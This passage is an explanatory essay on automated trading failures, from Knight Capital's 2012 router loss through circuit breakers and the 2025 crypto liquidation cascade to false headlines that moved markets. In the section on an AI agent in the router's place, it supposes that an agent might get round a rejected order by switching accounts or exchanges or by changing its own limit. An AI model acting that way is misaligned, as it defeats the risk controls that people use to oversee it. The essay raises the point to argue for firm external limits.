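People noticed the problem within minutes. Senior staff saw large positions building up as the market opened, and the New York exchange's chief executive said the exchange had contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening bell. Seven weeks later, at a hearing recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2012), the former high-speed trader David Lauer proposed attaching a supervisor's identifier to every quote so there would be someone to contact in an emergency. This might help in other cases, but the exchange had contacted Knight without it.

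Knight's staff took much longer to diagnose the problem. The unwanted shares landed in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions but not their limits, so whoever was watching had to know the limits by heart. It also lagged when trading was heavy, as it was that morning, and gave inaccurate reports. The 97 emails named the old feature at fault, but nobody used them to find the problem, even after trading began.

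Knight should have been able to stop the router before finding out what was wrong with it. The firm had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no guidance on when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading. Associated Press (2012) reported that the chief executive, Thomas Joyce, had undergone knee surgery the day before, which is another reason to decide in advance who may shut a system down.

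The last stage, waiting for the remedy to take effect, seems to have been short for the orders. Knight had disabled the program by 10:15, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), and by then trading volume was close to normal. But Knight still held the billions of dollars of positions it had already taken on. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the shares at a discount.

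Most of the delay therefore came after staff noticed the problem. The router was far faster than any person, but staff knew early on that something was badly wrong, and a single command to disconnect then would have saved most of the money.

### The remedy that spread the fault

During those 45 minutes, Knight's staff tried to fix the fault by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, which switched on the old Power Peg code when the new code was absent. The fault therefore spread from one server to all eight.

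Knight's staff reasonably guessed that restoring the old router code would help. The trouble had started the day the new software went into use, and going back to the last working version is often the safest response to a fault nobody understands. But the change had two parts, the code in the router and the flag on the orders, and the staff reversed only the first. The old code had been harmless because nobody was sending it flagged orders, and now it was receiving them. Restoring an earlier version is safe only if everything that depends on the change is reversed too, which was hard to check while Knight was losing $10 million a minute.

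The SEC's order does not give the time of this attempt, so it is impossible to say how much of the loss it caused. The staff's correction pushed in the wrong direction from the start, and applying it to three servers instead of seven would still have made things worse. This makes it different from the overshooting corrections that come from acting on old information.

Like Knight, another firm made a fault worse by fixing it. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) draws on interviews with people at more than 30 trading firms, brokers, exchanges and technology vendors. One firm had two runaway algorithms, the second because someone introduced a bug while repairing the first.

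Disconnecting the router would have been a safer improvisation, because it works whatever the cause. But a broker that disconnects may leave its customers unable to trade, and a false alarm at a firm of Knight's size would affect many of them. At an SEC meeting on trading technology in October 2012, Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" kill switch might be best. According to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, the panellists wanted several layers of thresholds, as well as time for explanation before the switch was triggered, which would have cost Knight another $10 million a minute on average.

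In a letter to the SEC, *Technology and Trading Roundtable*, R. T. Leuchtkafer (2012) argued that a manual switch can never be quick enough, because people need at least two seconds to make a complex decision. The trading firm Infinium reportedly took 24 seconds to kill a runaway algorithm. A manual switch is too slow to prevent harm that happens in milliseconds, but Knight's losses built up more slowly. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost $340,000 in two seconds and about $4 million in 24, and it could have survived either.

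### The market access rule

An automatic limit would have been faster still, and US law already required one. In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, includes an example similar to Knight's accident. A faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, will send 120,000 orders worth $720 million if people take two minutes to detect the fault. The SEC concluded that brokers had to check each order before it reached the market.

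*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a pre-set credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is out of bounds, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these limits, with narrow exceptions, and must review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

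Most of Knight's controls acted before orders reached the router, so they could not catch orders that the router itself produced by mistake. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault, but Knight did not do this. A price cap applied to child orders, but not to those whose parent orders arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. All 212 parent orders fell into that group.

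The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but nothing happened automatically when the account exceeded it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so at that rate it would have passed the limit in under a second. Knight eventually lost about 7 per cent of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been $140,000. Enforcing such a tight limit might have interrupted ordinary business, but a much looser one would also have worked. An automatic firm-wide limit of $100 million, for example, would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million.

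The rule had applied to Knight for more than a year. Before it took effect, Knight's staff checked the firm's controls and decided that the controls complied. But the staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes. The firm fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the certificate did not state that the firm's controls complied.

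The SEC had therefore foreseen this kind of fault and required controls fast enough to stop it. But the rule left each firm to judge whether its own controls worked, and the SEC did not establish until after the accident that Knight's did not work. Competition also discouraged thorough checks, because every check delays an order. Most of the firms that built their own trading systems told Chicago Fed researchers that they applied fewer checks to some strategies for this reason. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange the researchers interviewed had experienced at least one runaway algorithm.

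In October 2013, more than 14 months after the accident, the SEC (2013) announced its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, about as much as it had lost through the router in 70 seconds, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The rule is still in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations.

By then Knight no longer existed as an independent company. Its shares had lost three-quarters of their value in two days, and large customers had sent their orders elsewhere. On 6 August 2012, a group of investors paid $400 million for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares. Knight Capital Group (2012) acknowledged that without the investment, the loss of confidence and shortage of cash would have threatened its ability to operate. Knight merged the next year with Getco, a rival that had taken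 part in the rescue, as Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reported.

### If the router had been an AI agent

Knight's router was conventional software. Power Peg repeated a fixed instruction, without learning or interpreting anything, after a programmer had disabled the part that would have stopped it. The accident shows how much damage simple automation can do with a large enough account, and AI could not have made the missing limits more dangerous.

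An AI agent with the same permissions as Knight's router could lose money just as fast. An LLM takes longer than a router to choose each action, but an agent that is allowed to write and start programs can start a fast one. Unread warnings and the lack of a shutdown procedure would matter just as much, and so would an incomplete update, such as changing the instructions of seven agents and forgetting the eighth. The most useful remedy, a capital limit, would also still work, because it depends on the dollar amount and not on whether an order comes from a person, a router or an LLM.

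This particular bug would be less likely in a system run by AI agents. An agent that compared its trades with the customer's order might notice that the order had been filled. Another agent, assigned to read routine error messages, might have raised the alarm at 8:01.

Faults in an AI agent could be harder to catch. Power Peg's orders were repetitive, so a simple check for duplicates could have found them. An agent following a mistaken plan might send varied orders at sensible prices, and only the limit on total exposure would stop it. Diagnosis could also take longer, since an LLM may respond differently to the same input and engineers cannot trace its choice to a line of code. Power Peg could not look for ways around a limit, but an agent might respond to a rejected order by trying another account or exchange, or by changing the limit if it had permission. The rule's requirement that brokers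 keep direct and exclusive control of their limits was written with customers in mind, but it would apply equally well to an agent.

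## Trading halts since 2010, and the crypto sell-off of October 2025

A capital limit like the one Knight failed to enforce stops only one firm. Since the Flash Crash, US exchanges have also had price limits that apply to everyone trading a given share, and a smaller fall now halts the whole market. Crypto exchanges have no common price limits or trading halts. In October 2025, they automatically closed billions of dollars of customers' positions within minutes while trading continued.

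### Price bands for single shares

The US rule for single shares is called limit up, limit down, or LULD. Computers calculate a reference price for each share, its average over the previous five minutes, and exchanges must prevent trades more than a set percentage above or below it. The limit is 5 per cent for most large companies' shares and heavily traded funds, and 10 per cent for most others. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the example of a large company's share with a reference price of $25, which may trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

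If the lowest asking price drops to $23.75, the share enters a "limit state" for up to 15 seconds. Trading can continue within the band, and the limit state ends if someone buys at that price or the seller withdraws the offer. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes. In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day, so roughly eight in nine limit states ended without a pause.

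Such a band would have prevented the sales of Accenture shares at a penny in 2010. But the reference price follows the market, so the bands restrict only fast moves. Suppose a large company's share price falls by 1 per cent a minute, with trades spread evenly over time. The price is then about 2.5 per cent below its five-minute average. The official reference price can lag slightly further, because it changes only when the average has moved by at least 1 per cent, but the share price stays inside its 5 per cent band. At that rate, the share could lose 45 per cent in an hour without triggering a pause.

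### Market-wide halts

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close, however long the fall takes. A 7 per cent fall stops all US trading in shares and share options for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

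Exchanges have changed these thresholds several times, according to the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). They introduced the halts in 1988, after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6 per cent in one day. The original triggers were falls of 250 and 400 points, then equal to 12 and 19 per cent. The exchanges later raised them to 350 and 550 points, but share prices had risen much faster, so a fall of only 4.5 per cent triggered the first halt, on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow had dropped another 200 points, which closed the market for the day.

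The exchanges decided the earlier thresholds were far too sensitive, and in 1998 they replaced them with thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell about 9 per cent without reaching any of these. The present levels, which date from 2012, are a compromise between halting trading too readily and failing to halt it in a fall like that of 2010.

### Kill functions

European law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function. Under the rule, reproduced in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to. It must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, explained that a firm with several trading systems need not connect them all to one button,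 but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders at once. Trading venues also need their own kill function, which they use, for example, when a member cannot delete its own orders or when mistaken duplicates appear in the order book, according to the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*.

A person still has to notice the trouble and decide to use a kill function, so it is not a pre-set brake. It shortens only the last stage of the response. Most of Knight's delay came before that stage, so the duty to trace each order to an algorithm might have helped it more than a kill function. Cancelling orders also does not get rid of shares a firm has already bought. Enforcement has been uneven too, and ESMA (2026) issued guidance to national supervisors in February because their practices had diverged on matters including firms' pre-trade controls and testing.

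### Deciding before the fall

Even a faster human would have to detect the problem, diagnose it and decide what to do while prices were moving. With an automatic halt, people make the decision months or years earlier, when nobody is losing money. On the day, a computer only has to compare the index with a preset threshold. The S&P 500 is recalculated every second, so the computer can detect a 7 per cent fall almost at once.

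The halt then gives people time to find out what has happened. In the doubling model, a harm that doubles every five minutes grows eightfold during a 15-minute response. If a halt stops the growth after one second, the harm barely grows in those 15 minutes. The rule works the same way whether the cause is a runaway program, a false rumour or real news, so nobody has to diagnose it first.

Halting trading regardless of the cause is also a weakness, because it blocks justified selling too. Rule-writers also have to guess how traders will behave once they know about the rule. Since 2010, halts have interfered with one another in one episode, may have made the selling worse in another, and seem to have worked in a third.

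### 24 August 2015: halts that disrupted each other

On 24 August 2015, fears about the Chinese economy sent US prices down sharply at the open. The SEC counted 1,278 trading halts in individual securities, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds. Trading in these products stopped more than three times each on average, for at least five minutes at a time.

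Arbitrageurs can keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds only if they know that value. That morning, nearly half of the funds' underlying shares did not begin trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* links the delay to the exchange's practice of opening shares by hand. Arbitrageurs who could not value a fund had good reason not to trade it, which left its price to fall until it hit the lower band. Prices also hit the upper bands, and WisdomTree, which issues such funds, notes in *ETFs* (2016) that the rule interrupted the recovery as well.

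A large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 also swung violently, although all Nasdaq-listed shares had opened on time, so halts and late openings were not the whole problem. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, a paper for the SEC, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that trading had paused in 302 of 1,569 funds. Funds in the quarter with the biggest jumps in trading volume were 7 times as likely to pause as those in the quarter with the smallest, and funds that had lost the most standing orders were 5 times as likely to pause as those that had lost the fewest.

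The best predictor of a pause was how closely a fund normally moved with the S&P 500. The quarter of funds that followed it most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who wanted to get out of US shares quickly sold the funds that covered the whole market. A rule written for one security at a time handles this correlated behaviour badly. Pausing one share for five minutes may be sensible, but a fund can hold hundreds of shares, each with its own price band and reopening timetable.

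### January 2016: China withdraws its halt

China's stock exchanges introduced a market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall ended trading for the day. The index reached both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

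Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell while they still can, and so trigger it. The Chinese rule gave traders a strong motive to do this, because after the first halt the index had to fall only another two percentage points to shut the market until the next day. The American thresholds of 1997 were almost the same, at 4.5 and about 7 per cent, and had a similar result. Market professionals suspected at the time that setting the two triggers so close together had added to the selling after the first halt.

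In 2016 an advisory subcommittee to the SEC cited China when it recommended raising the first US threshold from 7 per cent back to 10. It wrote only that there was "some evidence" that selling pressure grew as prices neared the limit. Two bad days are not enough to tell how far prices would have fallen without the rule. Faster selling near a threshold could come from traders rushing to sell before a halt, or from the same bad news that had already pushed prices that low.

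### March 2020: four halts in ten days

The current US thresholds for market-wide trading halts had their first real test in March 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The S&P 500 fell 7 per cent from the previous day's close on four days that month, and trading stopped each time. The times and percentages come from the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
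|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Exchanges promptly halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, and all the shares in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second swings in quoted prices soon subsided. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Its members were exchanges and the brokers' own regulator, advised by large trading and investment firms, so they were judging a system that they ran or used. The group also could not observe what would have happened on those mornings without a halt.

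The CME does not receive the automatic messages that stop share trading, so its staff halted index futures by hand. Although they were already on a conference call that the New York Stock Exchange had opened before each halt, they needed about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 futures and options contracts in those intervals.

These were unusual tests because no machine had malfunctioned. Before three of the four halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their 5 per cent limit. On 16 March, the S&P 500 crossed the halt threshold about a second after the open, before most of its shares had traded on their main exchange. The fifteen-minute halts gave investors time to place orders and traders time to find buyers, but they were too short for anyone to learn what course the pandemic would take. The further fall in prices after every halt is therefore not evidence that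 the halts failed.

March 2020 also supplied the best evidence against a magnet effect. WFE, the exchanges' international trade association, examined detailed trade and quote records and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group instead cited the index's daily lows, which were down 6.07 per cent on 11 March, short of the 7 per cent threshold, and down 12.2 per cent on 16 March, short of the 13 per cent threshold. This argument is weaker, since a magnet effect should show in how quickly prices approach a threshold, which a daily low does not measure. Both arguments rest on very few cases, and three of the halts came within six minutes of the open, which left hardly any time for a rush to develop.

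The Chinese and American experiences are compatible if a halt's design affects how strongly traders rush to sell before it. The 7 per cent rule in New York makes traders wait 15 minutes, and the next threshold is six points further down, whereas the second Chinese threshold made them wait until the next day. The working group drew no conclusion about the American 20 per cent rule, which also closes the market for the day but has never been triggered.

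### Margin, liquidation and auto-deleveraging

Most crypto derivatives are perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price that never expire. Traders put up only a fraction of the bet's value as collateral, or margin. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) reports that some exchanges let customers hold positions worth up to 125 times their collateral, compared with about 10 to 15 times for share-index futures at the CME. At 125 times, a price move of 0.8 per cent against the trader wipes out the collateral.

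Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 as collateral and opens a $10,000 position that gains if a coin's price rises. A 10 per cent fall would use up the collateral, so the exchange's software sells the position when the price has fallen 9 per cent and $100 remains, which is called a forced liquidation. If the sale goes through before the price has fallen 10 per cent, the collateral covers the loss.

If the price jumps, or there are too few buyers, the sale may take place 12 per cent down. The loss is then $1,200, which leaves $200 owed to someone on the other side of the bet. The exchange pays this from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, the exchange turns to auto-deleveraging, which means it reduces or closes winning traders' positions and keeps part of their profit to cover the shortfall. Most exchanges choose whose positions to cut first by a formula that multiplies a trader's profit by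 the leverage used.

Clearing houses in traditional finance also share out losses, but largely by hand and with courts to settle disputes. An exchange whose customers are anonymous and keep control of their own coins often can't do this. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) points out that such an exchange has to restore its solvency by applying rules at the moment of the loss.

Each liquidation protects the exchange from one customer, but it also adds a sale to a falling market. Suppose that every $1 million of forced selling lowers prices enough to force another b million. As long as b is below 1, the total comes to

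1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b) million dollars.

The value of b rises when fewer buyers are waiting. According to the data company Amberdata, standing orders to buy Bitcoin futures within half a per cent of the market price averaged 65 per cent less during the worst 40 minutes of 10 October 2025 than during that afternoon. If b was 0.3 at the afternoon level, a figure chosen only for illustration, and rose in inverse proportion to the value of these orders, it would have reached about 0.86. Each initial $1 million of forced sales would then have grown to $7 million instead of $1.4 million. At 21:27 UTC only $170,000 of these orders remained, down from $54 million, so b may have exceeded 1 for a time.

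### 10 October 2025

The sell-off began with President Trump's threat of 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, according to FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025). Prices drifted down for hours after the day's first tariff news before the cascade started at about 20:50 UTC. Bitcoin fell by almost 15 per cent at its worst, and several smaller coins by more than 60 per cent.

A pricing rule on Binance, one of the largest exchanges, made the sell-off worse. Many customers there used USDe, a token designed to stay at one dollar, as collateral. USDe dropped to about 67 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar elsewhere. Binance's software worked correctly, but it valued collateral at the exchange's own market price. That bad input led it to mark down customers' accounts and liquidate positions that would have been sound at the price on other exchanges.

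Auto-deleveraging began soon after 21:15, the worst minute of liquidations. Chitra found that Hyperliquid, an exchange that publishes its trading records, closed about $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. The records show 34,983 closures affecting 19,337 accounts. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) puts the day's total at $2.047 billion and identifies several waves within five minutes. Some of the affected traders had bet on falling prices to offset losses on coins they owned. When the exchange closed those bets, the traders still held the coins but no longer had protection against further losses.

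No trading halt applied across crypto exchanges. SKrypto's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, a law firm's commentary, contrasts the common US rule for shares with crypto, where each exchange has its own system for interrupting trading or none at all. The exchanges' automated liquidation engines, like the stock exchanges' halts, followed rules set in advance and did not need AI. But while a halt stops trading, the engines traded to keep each exchange solvent, which moved prices further. They acted before many owners could add collateral, and some owners could not have acted anyway because their exchange's website or app had frozen.

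A halt across all exchanges might have helped. The cascade took about 25 minutes to reach its worst minute, and a 15-minute pause would have given customers time to add collateral and Binance's staff a chance to question the price of USDe. But it is hard to see who could impose such a halt. Crypto exchanges operate under many governments, and coins also trade on public blockchains that no exchange can stop. If only some exchanges halted, sellers would move to the others. A halt could also increase shortfalls if trading reopened at much lower prices.

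### Nineteen billion dollars or ten

Published figures for the liquidations differ by billions of dollars, partly because they cover different periods.

| Source | Period | Coverage | Positions closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTI Consulting | About a day | Crypto market as a whole | More than $19 billion |
| Amberdata | 14 hours | Nine exchanges | $9.89 billion |
| Amberdata | 40 minutes | Nine exchanges | $6.93 billion |
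| Amberdata | Worst minute | Nine exchanges | $3.21 billion |

Amberdata's three figures cover nested periods, and almost half of the 40-minute total fell within a single minute. The difference between its 14-hour total and the $19 billion is harder to explain. Ten more hours would probably add only a little, since Amberdata counted only about $3 billion in all the hours before and after the cascade. Wider coverage of exchanges may explain more of the difference.

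Double counting is another possibility. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026), a study of seven such events, warns that Hyperliquid's records attach each liquidation to both sides of the trade, so adding them up without correction doubles the total. Twice Amberdata's total is $19.8 billion, which may be a coincidence. Outsiders have little chance of finding out, because Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes, and researchers now depend on commercial data. The 40-minute and one-minute figures are more useful for judging speed, though they too come from a company that sells such data.

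These totals measure the size of the positions closed, not the money lost. The trader in the example above loses $1,000 of collateral on a $10,000 position. SKrypto's description of a $19.3 billion total as "value destroyed" is therefore misleading. The same source reports at least 1.6 million liquidated accounts, which is a better guide to how many people were hurt.

### Whether the market passed the test

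In *October's crash shows crypto has come of age*, Jenna Wright of LMAX Group, which runs trading venues for currencies and crypto, called the sell-off a real-time stress test that the market had broadly passed. Wright contrasted it with the systemic breakdown of 2022. The comparison is fair in that no major exchange failed in October 2025, whereas the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022 after using its customers' money. But prices in October 2025 fell further and faster than most risk models allow for.

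But the exchanges survived partly at the expense of customers who had done nothing wrong. Chitra estimates that losing accounts on Hyperliquid were about $100 million short, and that auto-deleveraging took between $45 million and $52 million more from winning traders than necessary. The estimate relies on a reconstruction from public data, and Chitra revised the method after criticism, but it suggests that the rule was cruder than it had to be. Chitra also proves, within a mathematical model, that no such rule can fully protect an exchange's solvency, its future revenue and fairness to traders all at once. Someone has to choose among these goals before a sell-off, because the market moves too fast to choose during one.

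### Trading through the night

US stock trading hours are moving closer to crypto's round-the-clock schedule. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) reports that the main exchanges planned to start overnight trading on 6 December 2026, mainly to serve investors overseas. Fewer people trade at night, so a given order can move prices further.

Trading safeguards will be looser at night than during the day. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), trades between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. must stay within about 20 per cent of the evening's reference prices, with wider limits for some cheap shares and for funds that use borrowing to magnify returns. The bands stay fixed all night, and a share that reaches one does not pause automatically. Its listing exchange may halt it for the rest of the session, but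 only if staff judge it necessary. The exchanges describe the arrangement as a first phase and intend to propose revised rules once they have data. Until then, staff will have to make a decision at night that software makes within 15 seconds during the day. In March 2020, the CME's staff took about a minute to halt the futures by hand, in daytime and with advance warning.

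## False headlines that moved markets in 2013, 2023 and 2025

In 2013, 2023 and 2025, false items on social media seem to have moved US share prices within minutes. None of them set off a market-wide trading halt, which responds to price moves whatever their cause. Each item spread through a loop of posting and reposting, which then fed the loop of buying and selling. This is an example of coupling, in which a fast loop in one domain feeds a fast loop in another. It is hard to govern because no authority oversees both loops.

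### The hacked tweet of 23 April 2013

At 1:07:50 p.m. New York time, a message on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account falsely reported that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, hackers who supported Syria's president, had taken over the account. In reaction to the message, the price of a Toronto-listed fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell 0.95 per cent in just over two minutes (Baldauf and Mollner, 2016, *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*).

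The first firm denial came at 1:10:02, from an AP reporter's personal account. Four seconds later a correspondent in the White House basement added another. Prices reversed direction at about that moment, and by 1:13 shares, bonds and oil were roughly back to their starting levels, according to Associated Press (2013).

ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes. By then, prices had been back to normal for about ten minutes. Prosecutors charged two alleged members of the group in 2014 and indicted them in May 2018, shortly before the five-year time limit for prosecuting some of the crimes ran out. Both men were still at large, according to The Washington Times (2018).

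### How software turns text into orders

*Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tag the words in an article and give each a sentiment score. The software adds up the scores to classify the news as good or bad for a company or the whole market. If "explosions" counts as −3, "injured" as −2 and every other word as zero, the AP tweet scores −5. A trading program set to sell index futures whenever a story from a trusted source scores below −4 can then send the order within milliseconds. A cruder program skips the scoring and sells as soon as certain words, such as "explosion" and "White House", appear together.

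Both designs trust the source without checking whether the report is true, and in this case the account was genuine but had been hacked. An LLM interprets a sentence far better than a word list does, but nothing in the wording of this one showed that it was false. Outside evidence was more useful. *Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) reports that some firms' systems looked for confirmation from other verified sources, the location of tweets and the wider market, found none, and did not trade on the news. Waiting for confirmation loses money when the news is true, because whoever sells first gets the best price.

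It is less clear who sold first. Rogow states that a keyword program set off the fall, but also that regulators had not identified the firm responsible, so this was an inference. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market-data company Nanex, told Gandel that people had probably made the first trades. The first high-frequency firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading algorithms respond within milliseconds. A person could read the twelve words and sell in that time, but the delay would also fit a program that received tweets through a slow feed or waited for a second signal.

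Hunsader thought that programs designed to follow the market then joined in and made the fall steeper. That is plausible, given how such programs work, but no published records separate trades by news-reading software from trades by people or by software that only watches prices. Some trading programs could already read tweets, which one supplier, Streambase, had let its clients feed into them since 2009.

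### The Pentagon image of 22 May 2023

Ten years later, Twitter users shared a picture of black smoke beside a building, claiming it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. Michigan Public (2023) reported that experts thought AI had probably generated the image. Two early tweets appeared at 10:09 a.m., according to Science Times (2023). The Russian state outlet RT repeated the claim to its more than three million followers, as did an account that posed as part of Bloomberg News and carried Twitter's blue check mark. Websites popular with day traders also spread it. The S&P 500 dipped by 0.3 per cent while government bonds and gold rose, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*. The local fire department denied the report just before 10:30.

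Accounts of the recovery conflict. The New Arab's *Fake image of a Pentagon explosion briefly goes viral* describes a ten-minute dip, which would mean prices had probably recovered before the fire department spoke. The Donut (2023), a news digest, reports that prices slid for half an hour and recovered only after the denial. Reports also differ on the size of the fall. WSB-TV quoted a tweet that put it at 30 points, three times the figure in Science Times.

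A move of 0.3 per cent can happen on an ordinary morning for no obvious reason, and the fact-checking site Snopes says only that the image "may have" caused it. Bonds and gold rose at the same time, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't show that trading software reacted to the picture.

The 2023 episode is the only one of the three in which AI probably made the false item, and it moved prices the least. In 2013, a twelve-word post on a trusted account moved them about three times as much. The comparison is rough because markets are more nervous on some days than on others, but it suggests that traders cared more about the source than about a realistic picture.

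### The tariff rumour of 7 April 2025

Share prices had been falling for days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs on 2 April 2025. On the morning of 7 April, a Fox News presenter asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he would decide. Less than two hours later, a much more definite version of his answer was on X (formerly Twitter). Most of the times below come from *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025).

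| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:09 | Share prices climb quickly |
| 10:11 | An X account with about 700 followers posts that Trump is considering a 90-day pause for all countries except China |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an account with 850,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, repeats it |
| 10:14 | The news site ForexLive warns that the source is unclear; at about the same time, presenters on the business channel CNBC mention the claim |
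| About 10:20 | Reuters publishes the claim, citing CNBC |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports the White House's denial |
| 10:38 | A White House account on X denies the claim |

US shares gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs led to multitrillion-dollar market swings* (2025). The S&P 500 then lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. The index opened 4.7 per cent down, peaked at 3.4 per cent above the previous close, and ended the day 0.2 per cent lower.

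Prices began to climb before the first known post, and nobody has traced where the headline came from. The owner of the small account said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. The owner of "Walter Bloomberg" told the Wall Street Journal that the market's movement had helped make it look credible. CNBC's presenters mentioned it while trying to explain why shares were rising. The rumour pushed prices up, which then persuaded people that it was true. Some of the systems that avoided trouble in 2013 had also checked a report against the wider market, but in 2025 that check would have confirmed a false headline.

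NBC News noted that many investors use software that searches headlines for signals to buy or sell, but it gave no evidence of what such software did that morning. There is better evidence that people reacted. NDTV's *This Is Madness* (2025) describes a head trader in Manhattan screaming the news across the floor, and a chief investment officer who didn't believe it but watched prices soar.

Two days later, Trump did pause many of the tariffs for 90 days. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) found that the average share in its sample rose by about 8.3 per cent that day. The swing on 7 April was similar in size, so traders who believed the false headline had not obviously overreacted to it.

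### Two loops without a common overseer

The three false reports differed in how many people could check them. In 2013, a correspondent inside the White House could tell at once that nothing had exploded there, and the first denial came 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the tweet. In 2023, the fire department took about 20 minutes to deny the report. In 2025, the claim was about what the president was considering, so only the White House could confirm or deny it, and 22 minutes passed between the first known post and the denial on CNBC. By then, prices had been near their peak or falling for a quarter of an hour.

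Faster or slower trading software would have made little difference to these delays, unless it was slower by many minutes. Most of the response time went on finding out whether the report was true.

Twitter could suspend accounts and exchanges could halt trading, but neither could do both. The market-wide halts were also a poor fit for the tariff rumour. Only falls trigger them, measured from the previous day's close, so the index could give back everything it had gained in ten minutes without coming near the 7 per cent threshold. The SEC can prosecute people who publish false reports to profit from them, but only long after prices have recovered.

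The links between social media and markets that spread the false headlines also spread the corrections quickly. The monitoring company PeakMetrics, in *When a Fake Headline Shakes the Market*, counted about 5,100 posts on X about a tariff pause between 10:15 and 10:39. The rate peaked at 520 a minute just as the White House account called the story fake. In 2013, prices began to recover within seconds of two tweets by individual journalists. No authority had planned either correction. Each worked because traders were watching the same network that had misled them, and because someone they believed was able to respond.

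### Who lost money

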